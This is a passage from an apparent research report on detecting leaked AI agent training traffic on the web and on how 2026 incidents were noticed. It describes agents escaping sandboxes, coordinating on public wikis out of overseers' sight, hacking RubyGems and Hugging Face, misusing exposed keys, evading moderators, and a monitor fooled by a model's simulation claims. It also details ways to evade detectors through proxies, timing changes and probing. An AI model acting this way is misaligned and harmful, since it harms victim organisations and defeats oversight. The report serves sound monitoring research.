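| The same tool server working through a fixed list of searches without a model | An AI agent, rather than its tools |
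| The same agent answering real users' questions | A training workload, rather than the agent |
| Crawlers and scheduled jobs of similar size | More than regular, automated traffic |

The frozen model is the hardest comparison and the most informative. Both runs should send nearly identical traffic at first, but the training run might later make longer or less repetitive series of searches, as some published runs did. The experiment would show how many hours or days an observer needs to tell the runs apart, and whether sampled records ever make that possible. If a detector couldn't separate them, it could still find large batches of agent tasks, but an observer would need other evidence to identify those tasks as training.

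Researchers would need to repeat this with synchronised and asynchronous training, with and without caches, and with different models. They should train the detector on some recipes and test it on others, then test it again on newer software several months later. The number of separate runs matters more than the number of requests, because thousands of steps from one run share the same quirks. Even if a detector found ten out of ten new runs, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

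Measuring the false-positive rate would require much more data. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 innocent sources without a false alarm. Confirming the rate of 9 in a million from the earlier base-rate example would take more than 300,000. A university laboratory can't create that many, so a carrier or CDN would have to run the detector on its own traffic. Somebody would then have to investigate the alarms, since a few of the sources presumed innocent might be real training runs.

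## Detecting declared and disguised crawlers on the live web

CDNs and bot-detection companies already distinguish bots from people in live traffic, using far more data than a university experiment could produce. Their figures show how much other traffic a leak would be mixed in with. These companies also deal with operators who try to avoid detection, which most of the experiments on agents did not test.

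### How much traffic comes from bots

In early June 2026, bots sent 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). The article presents this as a worldwide figure, but it comes from Cloudflare and covers only the sites Cloudflare serves.

The bots' share depends on which requests Cloudflare counts, because many bots request only a page's HTML, which holds its text and structure, while a person's browser often also requests dozens of images and scripts. Bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's public data.

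In 2025 most of these bots had nothing to do with AI. Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.2% of HTML requests to AI bots and 4.5% to Google's crawler, which Cloudflare Radar's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counts separately because it collects pages for both search and AI training. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) reports that other bots sent about half of HTML requests, more than people did. Bots may therefore have overtaken people on this measure well before the 2026 headlines.

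In a newer breakdown, PPC Land (2026) attributes 50.6% "of the total" to training crawlers and 10.7% to search crawlers, in a week when all bots together sent 57.4% of HTML requests. The two shares add up to 61.3%, more than the share for all bots, so "the total" presumably means AI crawler traffic only.

DataDome, which sells bot protection, counts AI agent requests on its customers' sites. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company saw nearly 25 billion of these requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than before. Agents that operate a browser sent only 58.2 million requests in September, but that was more than four times August's figure. Meta's Muse sent 19.5 million of them in its first nine days.

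The example training run sends 81,920 requests every ten minutes, or about 11.8 million a day. The table compares that daily figure with these totals, on the generous assumption that every request goes to a site the company protects.

| Background traffic | Average rate | Example run as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All requests that Cloudflare's bot detector analysed in 2024 | 46 million a second | 0.0003% |
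| AI agents on DataDome's network, July–September 2026 | 272 million a day | 4% |
| Browser agents on DataDome's network, September 2026 | 1.9 million a day | About 600% |

A run that only searches and fetches pages could easily go unnoticed in the first two totals, but one that trained a computer-use agent on live websites at the same rate would stand out. A sudden jump could also come from a new product, as when Muse's launch more than doubled DataDome's browser-agent traffic.

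### Names, addresses and signatures

Bots that want websites to recognise them can identify themselves in three main ways.

**A user-agent name** is text that a program sends with each request. OpenAI's training crawler sends the name GPTBot, but any other program can send the same name. In a survey by Fingerprint, a company that sells tools for identifying devices, 79% of 300 leaders in US financial services said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers.

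**Published address ranges** are harder to fake. The operator lists the addresses its bots use, and a website checks each visitor against the list. An impostor can copy a bot's name, but if it also forged a listed address, the site's replies would go to that address's real owner.

**Signed requests** identify the sender without relying on its IP address. The operator publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with the matching private key. A website that checks the signature knows that the sender holds the private key. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

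Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare calls a bot "verified" if it identifies itself honestly and does not abuse the trust this earns. A website can learn from verification who operates a bot, but it still depends on the operator to describe the bot's purpose.

Purpose matters because training agents don't fit the usual categories. Lyons (2026), in *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic*, describes how the CDN Akamai now sorts AI bots:

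- **Training crawlers**, such as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect large amounts of content for training models.
- **Search crawlers**, such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, build indexes for AI search.
- **Fetchers and agents**, such as ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and ChatGPT Agent, visit pages to answer a user's request or complete a task.

An agent in RL training visits pages to complete a task, as a fetcher does, but not at a customer's request. Lyons names no bot specifically for this work. Growth in "training crawler" traffic is poor evidence of more RL, because those crawlers mostly collect text for later use.

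A laboratory also has practical reasons to run training and products through the same systems. A model that will use a particular search tool after release should be trained with that tool, and building a second fetching service costs money. If training and products share a service, their requests reach websites with the same name, addresses and signature. A laboratory that had agreed to pause training could then say that all the requests came from customers.

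A change in volume might still reveal the training. Perplexity, an AI search company, sends 20–25 million requests a day to Cloudflare's customers under the name Perplexity-User. The example run would raise that by about half if all of its requests went to those customers. However, page fetches for AI users grew more than fifteenfold across Cloudflare's network in 2025, so an observer would need to know how many users the product had to tell training from ordinary growth.

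Cloudflare recommends that operators use a separate bot for each activity. If laboratories used a separate bot for RL and signed its requests, websites could recognise training traffic immediately, but this would depend entirely on the laboratories' cooperation.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known dispute over undeclared AI crawling began when Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages. They had disallowed Perplexity's bots in robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the crawlers it doesn't want, and had also blocked the bots by name.

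Cloudflare tested this in five steps:

1. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and put content on them.
2. It used robots.txt to prohibit all automated visits and set up rules to block Perplexity's declared bots.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains and received detailed answers about their content.
4. It checked which visitors had fetched the pages. When Cloudflare blocked the declared bot, requests arrived from software posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from several networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published list.
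5. It repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped, and when Cloudflare removed that instruction but served a block page, it stopped again.

Cloudflare then fingerprinted the undeclared crawler using machine learning and network signals. It reported matching traffic of 3–6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

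Perplexity objected that Cloudflare had attributed other people's traffic to it. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said the 3–6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. PC Gamer reported that Perplexity also suggested Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity.

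Perplexity (2025) also argued that its agents are not crawlers because they fetch pages in response to users' questions. The company says it doesn't store the content or train models on it. This argument concerns which rules should apply, not how Perplexity obtained pages that had blocked it.

Cloudflare's evidence for the basic behaviour is strong. Hardly anyone else could have known about the new domains, so Perplexity or a service working for it almost certainly fetched the pages. Perplexity's answers also became less specific when Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler.

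The evidence for the volume of requests is weaker. Cloudflare extrapolated from a few test domains to millions of requests by assuming that traffic with the same fingerprint had the same operator. If Perplexity's figures are right, at least 98.5% of those requests came from somebody else. Cloudflare did not publish the fingerprint, so outsiders can't check the assumption. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity needs access to websites.

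This dispute is encouraging for monitoring in one respect, because a CDN could group disguised traffic by its fingerprint even though it may have named the wrong operator for most of it. That traffic averaged 35–69 requests a second (3–6 million a day), a quarter to a half of the example run's rate.

Cloudflare could make Perplexity visit a page by asking it a question, but outsiders can't ask a model in training to do anything, so they couldn't repeat the most convincing part of Cloudflare's test.

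### What a CDN gains by comparing sites

In the earlier example, 10,240 websites each received eight requests in ten minutes, too few for most of their operators to notice. A CDN that served a fifth of the sites would see 16,384 requests to 2,048 of them, and could notice that the requests all came from software with the same unusual settings.

*Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* (AminAzad, Vargas and Martinetti) describes how Cloudflare makes such comparisons. Cloudflare's detector combines details of each request, such as the user-agent name, with the recent behaviour of the IP address and with totals for each software fingerprint and source network across all Cloudflare customers. A single website could collect the request details and some of the address's recent behaviour, but not the totals across customers.

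These comparisons are limited because traffic that looks strange on one site may be normal on another, so Cloudflare now builds a separate model for each bot-management customer. It doesn't train one customer's model on another's data, so these models don't add to its network-wide view of traffic.

The classifications are also uncertain. Cloudflare labels some requests "definitely automated" because they match a known fingerprint and others "likely automated" because a model gives them a high score. Lee and Elmore report that many sessions switch between a person and an agent, for instance when a shopper asks an assistant to check out. Their evidence comes from a script that tracks visitors' behaviour throughout a session and recorded 206 million events on 73,438 sites and domains in one day. Like the browser-level experiments described earlier, this method works only on visitors that run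 the script.

### Hiding behind home connections

Websites often block addresses that belong to data centres. Residential proxies get around this. The customer sends a request to the proxy company's gateway, which passes it to a phone, television or computer in somebody's home. That device contacts the website, so the request arrives from an ordinary household's address.

Bright Data, one of the companies that sell this service, advertises a network of more than 400 million home IP addresses, according to *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (buchodi, 2026). Some of the devices join through software that developers build into their apps. buchodi argues that AI companies depend on such networks because many websites block traffic from data centres. That argument concerns scraping, mostly for training data, but an agent that searches the live web during training would face the same blocks.

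**Timing can reveal a proxy.** The home device sets up the basic connection with the website, but the encrypted session runs all the way to the proxy's customer. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds between the website and the home device, and another 120 between the device and the customer, the website measures about 20 milliseconds for the basic connection and 140 for the encrypted session. For a direct visitor, the two times are nearly equal. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses such differences to label proxies.

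AminAzad and colleagues found that long delays identified residential proxies well in Cloudflare's laboratory but caused many false alarms on the real internet, for example in regions where most people use satellite connections. Cloudflare therefore added evidence about how IP addresses behave, and by 2024 its detector was flagging more than 17 million addresses an hour. The new version recognised 95% of the requests in one attack that the earlier version had missed.

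Even if the example run used a new home address for every request, it would use about 490,000 an hour, or 3% of the number Cloudflare was flagging. Blocking the flagged addresses would also block a lot of ordinary household traffic, because about four in five requests from active proxy addresses came directly from the households' own devices.

An observer on the other side of the proxy, near the customer, can use a similar timing gap. In a 2025 study summarised by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, this method detected only about 20% of single connections. The rate was low because many websites keep copies of their pages on CDN servers close to the proxy, which shrinks the gap. Combining the several connections opened by a single website visit raised detection above 70%. For a training run, the observer might be a carrier near the laboratory's data centre, if it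 captured every packet.

### How well proxy detectors hold up

Academic researchers have measured residential proxy networks by joining them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, ran devices for three services that pay people to share their internet access, and recorded 116 million connections. Their classifier needed only the first five packets of a connection. It detected 93% of the relayed connections, and 93% of the connections it flagged were relayed.

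Two years later, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond RTT* that this approach was fragile. They ran Huang and colleagues' strongest classifier on new data from Bright Data's network, where it found 99% of relayed connections. The classifier found only 8% when they simulated a simple change in the proxy's timing.

Ali and colleagues then built detectors that rely less on timing. Over 15 months they recorded about 900 gigabytes of traffic from an emulated Android phone that ran Bright Data's EarnApp while a script browsed the web. They tested what a home internet provider could detect from the device's connections to both the gateway and the websites, and what a website could detect from incoming connections alone.

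| Observer and task | Detection rate and false-positive rate | With the timing change |
|---|---|---|
| Home provider: recognise connections to the gateway | 97.9%, 0.01% | 97.9%, 0.01% |
| Home provider: recognise relayed connections with a simple model | 93.8%, 0.05% | 65.8%, 4.2% |
| Home provider: recognise relayed connections by matching them to gateway traffic | 99.6%, 0.01% | 85.6%, 0.01% |
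| Website: recognise relayed connections | 98.2%, 0.2% | Not tested |

A proxy can't easily hide its gateway connections because they last a long time and carry a lot of uploaded data. Matching traffic on both sides of the device also detects proxies fairly well. The researchers tried other disguises, including padding packets and splitting them into smaller ones. One combination of splitting and altered timing reduced the matching model's detection rate to 63%. The extra packets use bandwidth, and the delays slow the proxy.

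The website's alarms are less reliable when proxies are rare. With one relayed connection for every 200 direct ones, 71% of the alarms were correct. With one for every 10,000, about 5% would be correct. The 71% figure is based on only ten relayed connections. Ali and colleagues tested only one provider. They also generated the ordinary browsing themselves, so traffic from real households could cause more false alarms.

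A carrier with sampled flow records could not use these detectors, because they need the first 20 to 50 packets of each connection. Home internet providers could use them, but a training run's traffic might exit through thousands of providers around the world. These providers would learn which devices relay traffic but not who is paying for it.

### What residential proxies cost and leave behind

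The cost of residential proxies would not stop a frontier laboratory. Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* lists prices from $4 per gigabyte. Ali and colleagues' relayed connections averaged about 63 kilobytes. If each of the example run's requests were that size, the run would use about 740 gigabytes a day, at a cost of about $3,000. If each request loaded two megabytes, the cost would rise to about $94,000 a day, or $2.8 million a month.

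Proxies also make each request slower and less reliable. One extra second per call would add 20 seconds to a rollout with 20 calls, which a ten-minute step could easily absorb.

The risk of exposure is a bigger drawback. The proxy company has the customer's account and payment details, and its gateway handles every connection. The laboratory's staff would also know about the proxies, and any of them could tell someone. Websites still receive the text of each request, and they can usually see the customer's connection settings because the encrypted session runs through to the customer. A CDN could use those settings to group requests from thousands of home addresses, though it would need other evidence to identify the laboratory.

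Companies that run proxy networks also face risks. In January 2026, Google took legal action to remove the domains that controlled IPIDEA, one of the world's largest proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Most people whose devices were part of the network did not know it, according to SecurityWeek. IPIDEA's operators had paid developers to include proxy software in apps that these people installed. Google had seen more than 550 hacking and espionage groups use the network in one week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026).

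*Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* (iTnews, 2026) reports that Google worked with Cloudflare, the backbone carrier Lumen and the proxy-tracking company Spur to disrupt IPIDEA's network. Together they could draw on app data, website requests, flow records and lists of proxy addresses. Google says the operation removed millions of devices from the network.

The effect on the wider market was limited. In July 2026 Google acted against another network, NetNut, which it estimated had at least 2 million devices. By then it had seen operators who lost devices buy capacity from competitors, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). NetNut also let other companies sell its network under their own brands. A laboratory's requests could therefore pass through a company it had never dealt with, and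 an investigator who found the last device might have to question several firms to find the customer.

### Intermediaries and slower requests

Intermediaries such as search providers, page-fetching services and cloud browsers also obscure where requests come from. Detectors recognise this traffic as automated fairly easily. DataDome found that 99.3% of the Muse requests it sampled came from cloud and CDN addresses. Detectors have more trouble telling an intermediary's customers apart, which is also what Cloudflare and Perplexity disagreed about.

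Intermediaries cost little and save engineering work, so using one isn't evidence of an attempt to hide. They also leave a better record than a home proxy, because a search company may hold all of a customer's queries. An investigator with legal access to those queries might learn more than any CDN could.

Slowing or varying requests works well against a website that looks for sudden bursts, but less well against an observer who adds up a week of traffic from the same software. As with botnets, random timing can hide a regular pattern without changing the total traffic.

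Slowing down can also delay training. Suppose a synchronised run needs 1,000 ten-minute steps, or about a week. If the rate of web requests limits the run's speed, cutting that rate to a tenth would stretch the run to about ten weeks. The laboratory could keep its chips busy with other tasks or use stored web pages, but then the run would send fewer requests for anyone to detect.

Cloudflare is preparing further measures against undeclared bots. Lee and Elmore describe options that let websites send suspected bots through an endless maze of generated pages, or give them false prices and other invented facts. An agent that received such pages during training could get a low score for a task it had done well, or a high score for a wrong answer. A laboratory might avoid this by declaring its agents, but more sites could then block them.

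### Accidental leaks and deliberate hiding

An unplanned leak may have none of these disguises. The agent's software might send its default user-agent name, and the request might leave through the laboratory's usual gateway. A CDN could look for such leaks fairly easily by listing requests from a laboratory's known addresses that don't match any of its declared bots. Someone would have to investigate the list, because it would also include requests from employees' browsing and ordinary software.

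Some accidental leaks will look disguised, because agents can relay requests through other services, as some did in 2026. An indirect route is therefore weak evidence of the developer's intentions.

A developer trying to avoid detection can first send test traffic to sites that use commercial bot detection, see which requests they block, and adjust its remaining traffic. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem", because operators can learn to avoid a detector that always responds in the same way. Cloudflare plans to let websites vary their responses at random, which should slow this testing. Published detection rates probably overstate how well a detector would perform against a developer that had already tested its traffic.

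Hiding also has to work for every request, including those the developer doesn't know about. Cloudflare linked the undeclared crawler to Perplexity partly because it appeared just after Cloudflare blocked the declared one. A CDN could make the same kind of link if a training agent's normal request failed and a disguised request for the same obscure page followed a second later.

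## How the leaks of 2026 were noticed

Several leaks from OpenAI and Anthropic came to light in 2026. Outsiders found some of them, usually months later, by reading what agents had left on public websites. In other cases a victim noticed an attack in its own logs, or a laboratory searched its own records. No backbone carrier or CDN appears to have noticed any of the leaks first.

### The German wiki

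The best-documented case is DSE Wiki, the German wiki mentioned earlier, where agents left about 18,000 posts for one another. According to collusion.wiki, people had edited the 25-year-old programming site only about 20 times in the past decade.

The agents were working on timed web-research tasks, each with about five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for each later question. Many agents received the same questions, so an answer one agent posted could help others meet their deadlines. The agents were allowed only to read the web, but the wiki's old software accepted edits through ordinary page requests.

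The researchers got most of this timeline from the wiki's edit history and public visitor log. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the 2 June clean-up and the size of the June surge.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit a different public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful post on DSE Wiki, a list of useful links |
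| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent notices that a moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and creates a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The posts stop abruptly |
| 26 June | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visit in one day |
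| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits on another topic |
| 4 September | Von Arx and colleagues publish their findings |

The German wiki's moderator noticed the spam within nine days but had no reason to think that it came from an AI laboratory. Working that out took another three months. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* incorrectly reported that nobody noticed until late August.

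Von Arx and colleagues began their search after the Hugging Face attack became public, with no particular website in mind. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of software might let a visitor write to a site through a simple page request. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named the software behind DSE Wiki. They found the posts by working out what agents with read-only access might do, without needing traffic data.

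Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI:

- **Names.** The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone can choose such a name, so this is weak evidence by itself.
- **Addresses.** About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The other 250 or so edits fit the researchers' finding that some agents used Tor, Amazon's cloud or DigitalOcean.
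- **Visits from OpenAI.** Addresses linked to the company visited the wiki one day before the posts stopped, more than two months before the story became public.

OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios noted that a few days after the story broke, the company had still acknowledged only one of the newly discovered sites, the German wiki.

The sudden stop is harder to explain. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI discovered the message board and intervened. The visits support this, but the run might instead have ended on schedule. Sources quoted by Reuters said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before it became public, but that doesn't show they discovered it in June.

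### Why the posts didn't show whether the agents were in training

Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing because they could read only what the agents posted. OpenAI has the agents' written reasoning and the records that would show whether their scores led to weight updates.

Other readers of the same evidence disagreed. Ars Technica said the activity was probably internal testing of hacking abilities, although the tasks on the wiki were ordinary research questions. Willison called the agents "models being trained" but also described their work as a benchmark, which is usually a test.

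Nobody knew how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki. Willison also raised the possibility that agents that used it had scored well, so RL had taught later versions of the model to go straight there, which would point to training. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack makes this more plausible. The model most responsible for that attack had trained while agents could use an earlier, unauthorised message board on an internal server, and agents running the model later found a new way to build a message board. But agents can also find a site by searching, or by following links that other agents have shared.

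### How one discovery led to others

The first discovery took months, but others followed within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Reuters reported that other investigators looked for identical strings of data that had appeared on other sites around the same time, or for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa.

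In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents made almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They also exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on text-sharing sites.

At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests contained queries for FBI crime data and someone's access key, which the page also displayed. The agents had found such keys, which their owners had carelessly left exposed, and used them to get around limits on automated access to public statistics.

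Of these finds, the Vanderbilt page is the closest to traffic monitoring, because a count of requests helped expose the activity. But the count alone wouldn't have revealed much. The text in the requests showed what the agents were trying to do, and an observer of encrypted traffic couldn't have read that text.

### Searching a security scanner and a web archive

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach for the research organisation Transluce in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Urlquery.net visits a web address for a user, checks it for security problems and usually publishes a report. An agent that cannot reach a page can submit its address to the site and read the result. The researchers found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that looked like the work of AI agents.

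The stronger evidence of the leaks starts on 6 March 2026, when an agent was apparently looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally used a more elaborate workaround through the scanner. From mid-April, thousands of scans used the same workaround. The weaker evidence is from November 2025, when someone or something requested theme park statistics and Thai government data in bursts. Those requests were simpler, and an ordinary program could have sent them.

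In May and June, the agents also looked for security flaws in three websites that held the data they wanted: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. All three attempts were small, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded.

Most of these scans carried no signature from OpenAI. To link them to the wiki agents, Cable and colleagues used three kinds of similarity:

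- **Targets.** The scans and the wiki posts concerned many of the same data sources. Few people or programs would be interested in the same collection of unrelated statistics.
- **Tactics.** Both sets of agents used public websites as go-betweens when they couldn't fetch a page directly.
- **Timing.** The scans that used the elaborate workaround collapsed on the same day as the wiki posts.

Shared targets may be weaker evidence of a single operator than they seem. Several laboratories could use the same public set of research questions, which would send their agents to the same websites, and those agents could independently discover the same workaround. The timing is stronger evidence, because unrelated operators would have had little reason to stop on the same day. But it doesn't show why the agents stopped, since traffic to both sites would have stopped whether the run ended or OpenAI intervened.

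When a scan shows all three clues, they are strong evidence that it came from the wiki agents. Cable and colleagues attribute the Data USA and Australian attempts to these agents, but not the New Mexico one. On the day they published their study, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably covered the Australian attempt in the study, so it supports the method.

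The researchers also noticed that the possible agents only looked up information in November, but were getting around access limits by March, and that some were attempting to hack websites by May. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with agents learning over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. Gradual change is one of the few signs of training that an outsider might see. However, the November requests may have come from someone else, and tests of successive models could produce the same progression.

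A week later the team published a second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). This time they also used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves a page when a visitor asks. On 17 June, agents had used it to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes data on schools.

More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% used settings that matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google. The question is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who had reported racial harassment or bullying. The match is good evidence that the agents were trying to answer this question. It also suggests that they were being tested rather than trained, although a developer could train a model on the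 same question.

The tags point to OpenAI much more directly than the choice of website does. An impostor could have added them, but in June the public didn't yet know about the wiki agents or the names they used, so there was little reason to copy them.

The Canadian evidence was weaker. Arquivo.pt had saved 899 requests made to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, mostly about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen appeared to be attempts to find security flaws. The tactics resembled those OpenAI's agents used at about the same time, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

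### What the affected services noticed

Services under attack noticed much sooner than outside researchers did. They still couldn't tell who was responsible.

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the first agent package to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. The RubyGems team stopped new registrations on 12 May, described the traffic as an attempt to overwhelm the service, and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Registration reopened four days later.

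On 13 May, the security company Socket published *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), which showed that the packages were collecting data from UK council websites. Observers were puzzled that anyone would go to so much trouble for information that was already public.

The purpose became clearer once people knew about the wiki. The agents were apparently answering research questions and needed a way to fetch pages. A separate website automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages, and agents used that process to run their own code and retrieve the council pages. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys, but Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempt succeeded.

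The attack on RubyGems was linked to OpenAI on 11 September, four months after it happened. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed it as their author, and an AI-text detector classified a sample of the packages as entirely AI-generated. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, because they had looked for similar files and used the same page-fetching service, Jina. The packages also date from months before the wiki story, so nobody could have modelled them on it. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, whereas OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki case. Kitts and colleagues report that the company had not told RubyGems about any involvement.

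The attack on Hugging Face was attributed much faster and more firmly. Agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had used AI to analyse its security logs and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to a large group of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and a freely available one.

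Hugging Face could have noticed the attack sooner, since several of its security tools raised signals while it was happening, but nobody combined them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents had also encoded the data they took, which made some of the evidence hard to read. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys.

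OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents from the disclosure. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate other agents, which had broken into parts of the company's own network. The staff then found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

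This is the strongest attribution among the cases an outsider noticed first, because the two companies' records matched. But it depended on OpenAI finding the credentials and telling Hugging Face. Without that, Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, though nothing in its first disclosure suggests that it had.

### What the laboratories found in their own records

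OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around a block on internet access. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally left a file on the company's internal package server. On 12 May, an agent in another training run deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents began to reply. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

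On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port scan. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the package server unavailable. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed several problems and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack began.

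OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. The company says the managers in charge of security incidents did not understand in early July how important the message board was. An outside observer could not have seen the port scan because it took place inside OpenAI's network.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the records were hard to search. After the attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board in July, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of this material, and their data still missed a small part of the activity.

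Anthropic began to look for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an evaluation partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems while attempting a practice exercise.

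The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. Claude also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, during these incidents. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but PyPI did not know that it was a leak from a frontier laboratory. By then, 15 systems had installed it.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set of runs with internet access that its search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from RL environments. An automatic first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

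The four incidents came from seven runs, about one in every 1.3 million transcripts Claude read. Anthropic could find runs this rare because, unlike a carrier, it had full transcripts and a model to read them.

Transcript reviews can fail in other ways. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. The monitors classified the model's actions as harmless because it had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

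### The cases compared

| Case | First known activity | First noticed | Data used | Linked to a laboratory | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator, as spam | The wiki's own pages | By 4 September | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| urlquery.net scans | 6 March, perhaps November 2025 | By 23 September, by researchers | Public scan reports | 23 September | Strong for scans that match the wiki activity, weaker for others |
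| US Department of Education | 17 June | By 25 September, by researchers | Public web archive | By 30 September | Strong, from tags and tactics |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | By 30 September, by researchers | Public web archive | Not confidently | Weak |
| RubyGems | 5 May | By 12 May, by the RubyGems team | Its own registry | 11 September | Strong but circumstantial |
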